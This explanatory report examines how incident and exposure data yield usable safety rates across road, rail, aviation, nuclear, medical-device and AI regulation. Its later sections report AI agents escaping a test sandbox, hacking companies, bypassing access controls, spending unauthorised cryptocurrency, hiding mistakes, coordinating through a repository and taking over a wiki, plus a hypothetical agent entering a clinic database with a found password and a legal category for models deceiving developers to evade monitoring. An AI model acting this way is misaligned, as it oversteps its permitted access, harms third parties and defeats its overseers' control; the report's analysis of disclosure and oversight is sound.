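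Another remedy is a non-homogeneous Poisson process, a version of the model in which the rate can change over time. The Crow-AMSAA model, for example, assumes that the expected number of failures after m miles is a × m^b. If b is below 1, failures become less frequent as mileage grows. Such curves can fit gradual improvement but may miss a sudden deterioration after an update. The results can also depend heavily on the chosen curve. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* lists this as a weakness of earlier work on Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when the automation was switched off during driving.

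No remedy is likely to give a useful death rate for a single version. At 4 million miles a week, the whole fleet would have to run one version for about 34 weeks without a fatal crash to rule out a rate as high as that of human drivers.

### Repeated looks and outcomes chosen afterwards

The 5% risk of error in a 95% interval applies to a single calculation. Someone who recalculates the interval every quarter and announces the first significant difference has a higher risk of being wrong. If two rates are equal, five evenly spaced checks as the data accumulate give about a 14% chance of at least one falsely significant difference, and ten give about 19%.

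In March 2026, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 170 million miles. The figure was 94% over 220 million miles in the next release (Quartz, 2026), and it is now 95% over 271.3 million. Each total includes the previous one, so the three results are not independent. Repeated testing of the growing data still can't explain a difference as large as 3 crashes against 58. It does matter for deaths, where 2 against 6 is close to the threshold for statistical significance and the next release could fall on either side.

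Analysts usually correct for repeated checks by fixing the number of checks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each. With five checks, using a p-value threshold of about 0.016 instead of 0.05 at each one keeps the overall risk of finding a false difference at 5%. If data collection has no planned end, analysts can use a confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval that remains valid however often they check the data.

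Choosing an outcome after seeing the results causes a similar problem. The main IIHS comparison gives 20 rate ratios for different crash types, severities and numbers of vehicles. If there were no real differences, 20 independent comparisons would still have a 64% chance of producing at least one that looked significant. A critic could pick the crashes with cyclists, where Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate, and a supporter could pick the crash type with the largest reduction.

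Analysts can avoid this by naming the main outcome before they see the data and publishing all the others. Waymo says it publishes its benchmarks and planned analyses first, and evaluates an outcome once a power analysis indicates that it has enough miles to detect a difference. This makes it harder to select favourable outcomes, although Waymo still decides which ones to feature on its page.

If nobody named an outcome in advance, a simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.25% for 20 comparisons. According to the abstract of the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. The 91% reduction easily meets the stricter threshold, since Waymo had 2 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 22. The 40% reduction doesn't meet even the 5% threshold, because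 its interval, from 65% lower to 3% higher, includes zero.

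## How do other sectors get usable rates from mandatory reports?

US railroads and nuclear plants report both events and the amount of activity to their regulators, so anyone can calculate a rate by dividing events by activity. The US regulator of medical devices receives far more reports but has no count of how often people use each device. The table shows how the main US rules differ.

| Sector | What triggers a report | Where the exposure figure comes from | Usual rate |
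|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | Damage above $12,600 (in 2026) | Railroads' monthly reports of train-miles | Accidents per million train-miles |
| Airlines | Death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft | Airlines' reports of hours and departures | Accidents per 100,000 flight hours or departures |
| Private flying | The same | A survey of aircraft owners | Accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
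| Small drones | Serious injury, or more than $500 of damage to other property | No complete record | None that is reliable |
| Nuclear power | For the shutdown indicator, an unplanned rapid shutdown | Plants' quarterly reports of operating hours | Shutdowns per 7,000 critical hours |
| Medical devices | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either | No general record | None |

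### Rail

Railroads must report a collision, derailment, fire, explosion or similar event involving on-track equipment if the damage exceeds that year's threshold, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Rail Equipment Accident/Incident Data (Form 54)*. The agency (FRA), which regulates rail safety, adjusts the threshold every year to follow repair costs. The formula, which CustomsMobile's *Procedure for Determining Reporting Threshold* reproduces, combines the wages of railroad maintenance workers with an index of equipment prices:

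new threshold = old threshold × (1 + 0.4 × rise in wages + 0.6 × rise in equipment prices)

For 2026, the average wage rose 4.8%, from $39.11 to $40.98 an hour, and the equipment index rose 0.1%, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Monetary Threshold Notice* (2025). The formula raises the old threshold of $12,400 to $12,644, which rounds to $12,600.

Without this indexing, inflation would slowly push more accidents over the reporting threshold. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Adjustment of Monetary Threshold for Reporting Rail Equipment Accidents/Incidents* (2013) set the threshold for 2014 at $10,500. The agency's *Revision of Method for Calculating Monetary Threshold for Reporting Rail Equipment Accidents/Incidents* (2020) estimated that each $100 near the threshold corresponds to about 8 accidents a year. At that rate, if the threshold had stayed at $10,500, railroads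 would file roughly 170 more reports in 2026, about 9% of the yearly average of 1,850 from 2014 to 2018. The $1,000 threshold in the Standing General Order is not indexed.

Indexing can also distort the count. Until 2021, the FRA's formula overstated the rise in equipment costs, so the threshold rose too fast and excluded accidents that should have been counted. The agency expected the corrected formula to add an average of 140 reports a year between 2019 and 2028. Because railroads don't report accidents below the threshold, it had to estimate this number by assuming that accidents just below the threshold follow the same pattern as those just above it. The extra reports would cost the industry about $20,000 a year.

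Railroads report the denominator as well as the accidents. Every railroad must file its train-miles each month, along with employee hours, yard switching miles and passenger-miles, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Injury/Illness Summary*. Under the 2002 edition of the agency's rules, a railroad with no reportable accident that month had to state this on the form. Readers can use this "nil return" to distinguish a month with no reportable accidents from one in which the railroad failed to file. When a robotaxi company files nothing under the federal order, readers can't tell whether it had no accidents to report or failed to report them.

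The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Railroad System Safety and Property Damage Data* (2012) lists 1,900 accidents in 2009 and 1,859 in 2010, excluding those at grade crossings. The count fell by only 2%, but trains ran 6% further in 2010, so the rate fell by almost 8%, from 2.86 to 2.64 accidents per million train-miles.

The Association of American Railroads' *Freight Rail Safety Record* (2026) puts the train accident rate for 2025 at 14% below that of 2024 and about 40% below that of 2005. The association is an industry body, but it uses the FRA's data. The older official series gives a rate of 4.14 for 2005, and a 40% fall from there would put the 2025 rate at about 2.5, hardly lower than in 2010. If the two series use the same definitions, nearly all of the improvement since 2005 had happened by 2010, and the rate in 2024 was somewhat higher than in 2010.

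Canadian and American train accident rates are hard to compare because the two countries count different accidents. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2025) recorded 829 accidents over 89.09 million train-miles in 2025, or 9.31 per million, almost four times the American rate. But 252 of those accidents happened at crossings or involved trespassers, two groups that the American rate mostly leaves out. Another 229 were derailments of one or two cars away from the main track, and many of those would probably fall below the American damage threshold. Each country's series is still good for tracking its own railways.

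Even when every incident is counted, rates vary by chance. Canada's rate was 8% lower in 2025 than in 2024, with a 95% interval from 17% lower to 1% higher. In the first half of 2026 it was 9.15, compared with 9.18 a year earlier, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2026).

American railroads write their own accident reports, as robotaxi companies do, but government inspectors check them. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Fiscal Year 2025 Enforcement Report* (2026) lists accident reporting among the areas in which inspectors cite violations, alongside track, signals and equipment. During inspections and investigations, the agency can also ask for information on accidents below the $12,600 damage threshold for reporting, which gives it some chance of noticing a railroad whose estimates fall just below that figure suspiciously often.

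### Aviation

US law defines an aircraft accident by its physical consequences. According to the eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, an accident takes place between the moment when anyone boards intending to fly and the moment when everyone has got off, and it involves a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. Each of these terms has its own definition:

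- A death counts if it follows within 30 days of the accident.
- A serious injury includes most broken bones, damage to an internal organ, and anything that requires more than 48 hours in hospital.
- Substantial damage affects the aircraft's strength, performance or handling and would normally need a major repair. Dented skin, burst tyres and the failure of a single engine don't qualify.

Inflation doesn't affect a threshold like this one. A broken leg counted as a serious injury in 1990 and still does. The rules contain one dollar threshold, $25,000 of damage to property other than the aircraft. Exceeding it requires the operator to notify the authorities of an incident but doesn't make that incident an accident. The definition also counts some odd cases as accidents, such as a flight attendant breaking an ankle in turbulence on an aircraft that lands undamaged.

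After an accident, the aircraft operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately and file a written report within 10 days. The NTSB is independent of both the airlines and the aviation regulator, and its job includes establishing the facts and probable cause of every civil aviation accident in the United States (NTSB, 2022). A company's own account therefore rarely settles what happened or how severe the accident was.

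Airlines report their departures and flight hours to the Department of Transportation every month, and the NTSB publishes accident rates per departure and per flight hour. Having both helps because much of the danger lies in takeoff and landing, so an airline with many short flights has more opportunities for an accident in each hour of flying.

Private pilots don't have to report their flight hours, so the Federal Aviation Administration estimates them from an annual survey that asks a sample of aircraft owners how many hours their aircraft flew. Owners who respond may fly more than those who don't, which would inflate the estimate and make private flying look safer than it is. This error matters little when the difference between accident rates is large. In 2019, airlines had roughly 0.2 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, while general aviation, which is mostly private flying, had between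 5 and 6, a difference too large for any plausible survey error to explain.

Small changes in a rate may be due to chance. The NTSB's fatal accident rate for general aviation rose about 3%, from 1.029 per 100,000 hours in 2018 to 1.064 in 2019. With little more than 200 fatal accidents a year, chance alone gives each rate a margin of error of around 13%, and any error in the hours would add to that.

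### Small drones

The NTSB's definition of a drone accident has changed more than its definition for other aircraft. From 2010, substantial damage to a drone counted as an accident only if the drone weighed at least 300 pounds. AINonline (2022), an aviation news site, explains that without a weight limit the NTSB would have had to investigate numerous crashes of small drones. In 2022 the NTSB replaced the limit with a test of whether the drone holds an airworthiness certificate, the formal approval that ordinary aircraft need. As a result, it now counts a crash in which a certified 90-pound delivery drone breaks apart in a field, but no longer counts one in which an uncertified 400-pound drone suffers substantial damage alone. Deaths and serious injuries count under both definitions, so accident counts limited to those can be compared across the 2022 change.

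The FAA's Part 107 rule gives operators of most small commercial drones 10 days to report a serious injury, a loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. This threshold is clear, but the rule doesn't require operators to report flight hours. An analyst therefore has to estimate the hours from registrations and surveys, and must guess how often each registered drone flies.

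Suppose operators report 100 accidents in a year and the drones flew between 2 and 8 million hours. The rate is then between 12.5 and 50 per million hours, a fourfold range even if operators reported every accident. They may well not report them all, because if a drone cracks a car's windscreen and nobody sees whose drone it was, the FAA depends on the operator's honesty. The $500 threshold is also not adjusted for inflation.

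### Nuclear power

Nuclear plants in the United States must report a long list of events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), some by telephone within hours and most in writing within 60 days. The reports range from equipment faults to emergencies, and a total of all of them would mean little. For a rate, the NRC uses one well-defined event, the unplanned scram, which is a rapid shutdown of the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Archived FAQs* give the calculation:

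indicator = unplanned scrams while critical in the last four quarters × 7,000 ÷ hours critical in the same quarters

A reactor is critical while it sustains a nuclear chain reaction, and 7,000 hours is about 80% of a year. A plant with 2 scrams in 8,000 critical hours scores 1.75. A plant that scores above 3 can expect closer attention from the NRC. The NRC doesn't calculate the indicator for a plant with fewer than 2,400 critical hours, because a single scram could push the score above 3. At 2,400 hours, one scram gives a score of 2.9.

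The numerator and denominator both cover only periods when the reactor is critical. In 2003, operators at the Salem 2 plant in New Jersey shut the reactor down after a control rod had dropped into the core. The NRC's inspectors at the site wanted to count this as a scram, but the ruling went against them because the chain reaction had already stopped. The hours after it stopped weren't in the denominator either, so counting the event would have created the same mismatch as dividing robotaxi crashes under human control by automated miles.

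Other rulings show how much work a simple count requires:

| Event | Counts? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Several plants shut down because of the 2003 blackout in the electricity grid | Yes | External causes are not exempt |
| Operators shut down early, at 28% power instead of the planned 25%, because of a suspected fault that proved minor | Yes | The shutdown departed from the plan |
| A software error at Oconee 3 unexpectedly raised reactor power from 3% to 6%, and the control system then shut the reactor down | No | The control rods moved at normal speed, not rapidly |

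The count omits the Oconee event, which was arguably the most worrying of the three. A narrow definition makes the count consistent from plant to plant, but it misses some failures that matter. The NRC still has its event reports and inspections for those failures.

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, plants submit their indicator data voluntarily each quarter, and every operating reactor took part from the first submission in April 2000. The Commission sends inspectors to verify the data. A plant would also find it hard to hide a scram, because the law separately requires plants to report it.

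A published rate can also change how people behave. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, once warned that too much emphasis on scrams could lead to unsafe practices among plant staff, according to correspondence published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An operator who knows that scramming the reactor manually will count against the plant might wait a few seconds longer to do it. Industry representatives later objected to counting manual scrams and proposed counting "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead. Plants began a six-month trial of that measure in October 2000, according to the NRC, but the indicator still includes manual scrams.

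### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million medical device reports a year. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. Reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients.

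The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE and warns users not to calculate incidence from it. Some events go unreported, reports can be wrong, and it may be that no one checked whether the device caused the harm. MAUDE also doesn't record how often devices are used. Both the exposure and the reporting probability in the basic relation are therefore unknown.

Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) estimated a rate for surgical robots by combining incident reports with exposure data from another source. They collected 10,624 MAUDE reports on robotic surgical systems and instruments from 2000 to 2013, which included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. For the denominator they used operation counts published by Intuitive Surgical, whose da Vinci robot dominated the market. Surgeons performed more than 1.7 million robotic operations in the United States between 2007 and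 2013. They found 83.4 injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations (95% confidence interval 74.2 to 92.7), or about one in 1,200, a rate that stayed fairly constant from 2007 onwards.

The rate for surgical robots covers reported harm, and the true rate could be higher or lower. Surgeons and hospitals surely failed to report some injuries, but a report doesn't establish that the robot caused the harm, since patients sometimes die in operations where all the equipment works.

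Counts of malfunctions were much less stable. In 2012 Intuitive began to report many instrument faults that had harmed nobody, and malfunction reports rose steeply. Recalls, lawsuits and press coverage drew attention to the robots at around the same time, and the FDA named such publicity as one possible reason for the increase in reports. Dividing all reports by the number of operations would have made the robots seem suddenly less reliable. The rate of injuries and deaths is a better guide because it depends less on what the manufacturer regards as a malfunction, although lawsuits can also add old injuries to the record.

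Alemzadeh and colleagues also found that injuries, deaths and switches to a non-robotic technique were 2.2 times as frequent per operation in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology. Heart surgery is more dangerous with or without a robot, so the higher rate doesn't mean the robot performed worse there. A fair comparison would need the rate for the same operations done by other methods.

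### AI-enabled devices

Reports on medical devices that use AI are fewer and harder to interpret. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) linked 943 MAUDE reports to 823 such devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all of the reports and most devices had none, so the average of just over one report per device describes almost none of them.

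Babic and colleagues give reasons to doubt that few reports mean few failures. The reporting form suits a device that breaks or injures someone, but an AI system can become less accurate because the patients differ from those in its training data, without any single case looking like a malfunction. If both the software and the radiologist miss a tumour on a scan, the hospital may never learn that there was anything to report. This kind of error is probably far less likely to be reported than a snapped surgical instrument.

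When reports increase, the cause is seldom clear. In February 2026, Reuters examined TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years before the maker added AI in 2021, and at least 100 from then until late 2025. The yearly number rose about ninefold. Integra, the company that now owns the product, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. The increase is still ample reason to investigate, but without the number of operations before and after 2021, we can't rule out that the device became more dangerous, that surgeons used it more often, or both.

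### Disproportionality analysis

Drug regulators have lived with missing denominators for decades. They know how many reports mention a drug but often not how many people take it, so they ask whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of the drug's reports. In this invented example, a database contains 201,000 reports:

| | Liver injury | Other side effects | All reports | Share with liver injury |
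|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 40 | 960 | 1,000 | 4% |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 | 1% |

The proportional reporting ratio is one share divided by the other, here 4% ÷ 1%, or 4. Many analysts prefer the reporting odds ratio, which divides the product of one diagonal of the table by the product of the other: (40 × 198,000) ÷ (960 × 2,000), or 4.1. Drug X easily meets a common rule for treating a drug and side effect as a signal, which requires a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a statistical test showing that chance is an unlikely explanation.

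A signal is a reason to look more closely, but the ratio of 4 doesn't mean that Drug X quadruples the risk. The table would be the same whether the 40 cases came from 100,000 patients, a rate of 4 in 10,000, or from 4 million, a rate of 1 in 100,000.

The ratio also changes when people's reporting habits do, even if the rate of liver injury stays the same. If a newspaper article about Drug X and the liver doubles the number of liver reports to 80, the share rises to 7.7% and the ratio to almost 8. If instead a scare about nausea brings in 1,000 extra nausea reports, the liver share halves to 2% and the ratio also halves.

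Drug safety analysts use a drug's other reports in place of the number of people taking it, much as quasi-induced exposure uses the number of times a fleet's cars are struck in place of its mileage. The other reports are a weaker substitute because their number depends on the drug itself, whereas how often a car is hit from behind depends mostly on other drivers. And like a fleet's crash mix, the share of a drug's reports that mention each side effect can't reveal a drug that causes every side effect five times as often as its competitors.

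### Why some sectors succeed

Exposure data make the biggest difference to whether a sector has a usable rate. Small drones have a clear reporting threshold and medical devices have a huge number of reports, but neither sector has a dependable rate. Private flying has a usable rate because it has a survey of exposure, even though the survey is imperfect. A legal duty to report exposure is the surest way to get the data, though the nuclear indicator works without one because every plant takes part and inspectors check the figures.

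A stable reporting threshold matters mainly for trends. Aviation keeps its threshold stable with physical definitions, and rail uses an index. Physical definitions seem preferable where they are practical, since nobody has to estimate a repair bill or maintain a formula. But they tend to capture only fairly serious events, so a sector with few of those may need to count minor damage as well.

Independent investigation improves the numerator, because someone other than the company decides what happened. But it is expensive. When a member of the public asked for every rail accident to be investigated, the FRA said it lacked the resources. It instead investigates selected accidents and routinely checks the companies' paperwork. For medical devices, the manufacturer usually investigates its own product, and the FDA doesn't verify most of the reports.

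Medicine also shows that record-keeping can supply the missing denominator. The joint registry for England and Wales set out to record every hip replacement, including the implant model, and any later operation to replace the implant. In 2010 its data showed that surgeons had to replace about one in eight implants of a particular metal model within five years, and the manufacturer, DePuy, recalled it worldwide. Reports of failed hips alone could have revealed a problem, but they couldn't have shown how many implants of the same model were still working.

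## What do AI incident rules outside road transport record?

Lawmakers have also begun to require incident reports from AI companies outside road transport. The new rules resemble those for medical devices more than those for railroads, because companies must report certain harms but not how much people use their systems. The table compares four sets of rules with a voluntary reporting format from the OECD.

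| Rules | Who reports | Trigger | What counts as knowing | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Actual harm or a rights violation | Awareness of the incident, with at least a reasonable likelihood that the system caused it | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | Signatories that provide the most capable general-purpose models | Actual harm, a rights violation or a serious cybersecurity breach | Awareness or reasonable suspicion that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
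| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Actual harm, or one kind of deceptive model behaviour | Discovery of the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of similar models | Largely as in California | A determination or a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred (accounts differ) | 72 hours |
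| OECD common reporting framework | Nobody has to | Up to whoever adopts it | Not specified | None |

None of the five appears to require a figure for users, queries or deployments. Each can therefore supply a numerator at best.

### The European rules

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes, as DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, explains:

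- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law's reporting article, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, requires providers of high-risk systems to report such incidents to national authorities. A provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. It must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. It may send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline.

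The EU has postponed much of the law on which this duty depends. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The main high-risk rules will now apply from December 2027 to systems used in fields such as recruitment, education and biometrics, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and its start date of 2 August 2026 seems unchanged. But the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and the duty of deployers (the organisations that use the systems) to tell providers about serious incidents. Article 73 therefore probably covers few systems, if any, before December 2027, so a low count of reports until then would not be evidence of safety.

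The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template, and took comments until 7 November 2025. It does not appear to have published a final version. According to the law firm Hunton, an incident or malfunction under the draft can be a misclassification, a sharp drop in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour. The provider must report it only if it leads to one of the four outcomes. For example, if a recruitment tool's accuracy collapses and the provider fixes it before anyone relies on the results, the provider does not have to report it.

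Overlapping laws can also remove events from the count. For AI medical devices, Article 73 as adopted in 2024 covers only rights violations and leaves most incidents to the medical device rules. An analyst counting all deaths linked to high-risk AI would have to combine at least two sets of reports with different definitions.

The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for these models, which companies can choose whether to sign, offers one way to comply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the code's deadlines: 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The 5-day category includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a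 trained model), so a company may have to report a break-in even if nobody was physically harmed.

The code also requires an update every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident that takes six months to resolve would produce about eight reports. Unless those reports share a stable incident identifier, analysts will face the same duplication problem as in the federal crash data.

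### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires reports of "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
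3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

The first three categories require actual harm. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments had narrowed some categories this way. Only the fourth depends on how a model behaves, and the developer must judge whether that behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

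The report can be very short. It has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also report incidents through the state's portal (Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*). The Governor's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

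Outsiders won't see these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The office must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary every year, starting on 1 January 2027. Each summary will cover the incidents the office has reviewed since the previous one, whenever they happened. An incident from early 2026 that a company discovers in 2027 would therefore appear in a later year's figures, much as Tesla's late crash reports would if an analyst sorted them by report date.

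The number of reports may also change when risk does not. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers. If the Legislature acts on a recommendation, the number of reports could jump or fall. A developer may also comply by following an equivalent federal reporting rule that the state has designated. That rule need not require reports to California, so those incidents could disappear from the state's count.

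New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the law brought it largely into line with California's.

Accounts from December 2025 differ on what starts the 72 hours. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the clock starts when the company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote a version in which it starts when the company determines that one has occurred. If a company has good reason to believe on a Monday that its model injured someone, but needs three weeks to confirm it,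 the first version requires a report by Thursday, while the second allows until 72 hours after the confirmation.

Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The report argues that California still needs to ensure that companies give the government enough information on serious incidents.

The OECD's framework could make such reports easier to combine because it provides a common format for describing incidents. The Commission says the EU's approach seeks to align with it. A common format helps analysts recognise the same event in two databases, but the framework does not require anyone to report incidents.

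### Why "airbag deployed" is easier

It is easy to establish whether an airbag opened, and the car usually records when it did. Under the Standing General Order, the duty to report a crash also depends on whether the automation was on, not on who or what caused the crash. Most of the AI rules make causation part of the reporting threshold, so a company has to judge causation before it knows whether it has an incident to count.

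Suppose a chatbot gives an elderly man wrong advice about his heart medicine, and he dies two weeks later. He had several illnesses, and he may not have followed the advice. In the EU, the death is reportable if the system indirectly led to it. In California, it is reportable only if loss of control of the model caused it, and a wrong answer may not count as loss of control. Two honest companies could easily decide such a case differently. DLA Piper notes that the AI Act leaves many terms in its incident definition vague or undefined.

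Harm can also appear long after an AI system acts, and far from the company that built it. If a coding model introduces a fault into a water company's software, the pumps may not fail until the following winter. By then the engineers may not know who or what wrote the faulty code, and the model's developer has no equivalent of a car's telemetry to alert it to the failure.

Rights violations are even harder to record, because they may be visible only in statistics. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs through a recruitment tool, which invites 300 of the men and 240 of the women to interview. About 60 women have lost an interview because of the tool, but nobody can identify them, and each rejection looks normal by itself. A court may take years to decide whether the tool broke the law. Even after a ruling, one analyst might count one incident while another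 counts 60.

Sometimes the organisation using the system doesn't know that a model was involved. A bank may buy a customer-service product from a vendor that runs it on another company's model, and may log a harmful answer as a software fault, so the model's developer never hears of it. New York's law allows a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge in its report if an unaffiliated company has modified the model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That makes it easier to file an incomplete report, but developers still can't report incidents they never hear about.

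All of these problems make incidents less likely to be reported, but the size of the effect depends on the kind of harm. A death during a cyberattack is much more likely to be reported to a regulator than a biased rejection.

### One break-in under two regimes

Suppose a Californian developer sells a model in Europe, where a delivery firm uses it as an agent to plan routes. The agent finds a password in a public code repository, uses it to enter a French clinic's database, and copies 40,000 patient records to look for addresses. The clinic shuts down its booking system for a day. The incident causes $2 million in damage and no injuries. The developer learns of its model's role on 1 March.

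If the developer has signed the EU code, this is probably a serious cybersecurity breach. The first report is due by 6 March, and updates follow every four weeks.

California doesn't require a report of this event, so only the European count includes it. Nobody accessed or altered the model's weights, the $2 million in damage is far below the $1 billion threshold, nobody was killed or injured, and the agent didn't deceive its developer.

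If the shutdown had delayed a patient's treatment and caused an injury, the answer under California's SB 53 might change. The developer would have to decide whether the shutdown or the illness caused the harm, and whether an agent still pursuing its assigned task counts as a loss of control, which SB 53 does not define. If it decided that the shutdown caused the harm and that the agent's behavior was a loss of control, the report would be due by 16 March.

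In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California said the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons for this: the law covers only incidents with deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. The lack of any injury is the better explanation. The second reason is doubtful because the exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to elicit such deception, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

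California may widen its reporting threshold. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules and to look for ways to extend the reports to loss-of-control incidents (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). That would capture more of the events that worry people, but soon after counting began, new counts would no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

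### OpenAI's 19 published cases

Most of what outsiders know about such events comes from voluntary disclosure. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI set up a page for cases in which its models had acted against instructions or without authorisation. The page listed 19 cases by 16 October 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it.

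OpenAI doesn't publish an exposure figure alongside the nineteen cases, so they could come from a few thousand risky tasks or from many millions. It also chooses which cases to publish, giving priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). These criteria are sensible for helping other developers learn from the cases, but they may leave out repeats. The first model to hide its mistakes in some new way is more likely to be included than the fiftieth to do so in the same way. OpenAI cautions that the reports don't reflect how often misalignment occurs (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*).

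It is also unclear what the 19 is a count of. One report covers 27 summaries into which a model had inserted unrelated instructions for itself. Another covers models that used a software repository as a message board, together with an earlier episode in which a model uploaded test files. The problem is most obvious in a case that could be counted as one incident or as roughly 17,000. Outside researchers found that many posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki and made the case public before OpenAI did, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

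The monthly pattern is just as hard to interpret. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and the others range from January to 6 October. The models may have behaved worse in those two months, or OpenAI may have searched those months' records more thoroughly. Since then, OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, and has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. The monitoring should raise the share of incidents OpenAI finds, while the block should reduce the number that happen, so next year's count could stay the same even if both changes work.

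Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. Anthropic said in July that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. KQED noted at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of frontier models to have disclosed containment failures, and that the others' silence didn't mean they had had none. Reports stating that no incidents occurred, like those American railroads file, would help to settle whether the other developers had had any.

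### The Medicare breach and the reporting delay

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. It sent the notification to a low-level public email inbox (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*).

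Of the 84 days of total delay, 44 to 74 passed before OpenAI knew of the breach and 10 to 40 afterwards, depending on the date of the discovery in August. Anyone who counted June's incidents at the end of July would have missed this one and probably several others. OpenAI published four June incidents in October, and it had learned of three of them only in August or September.

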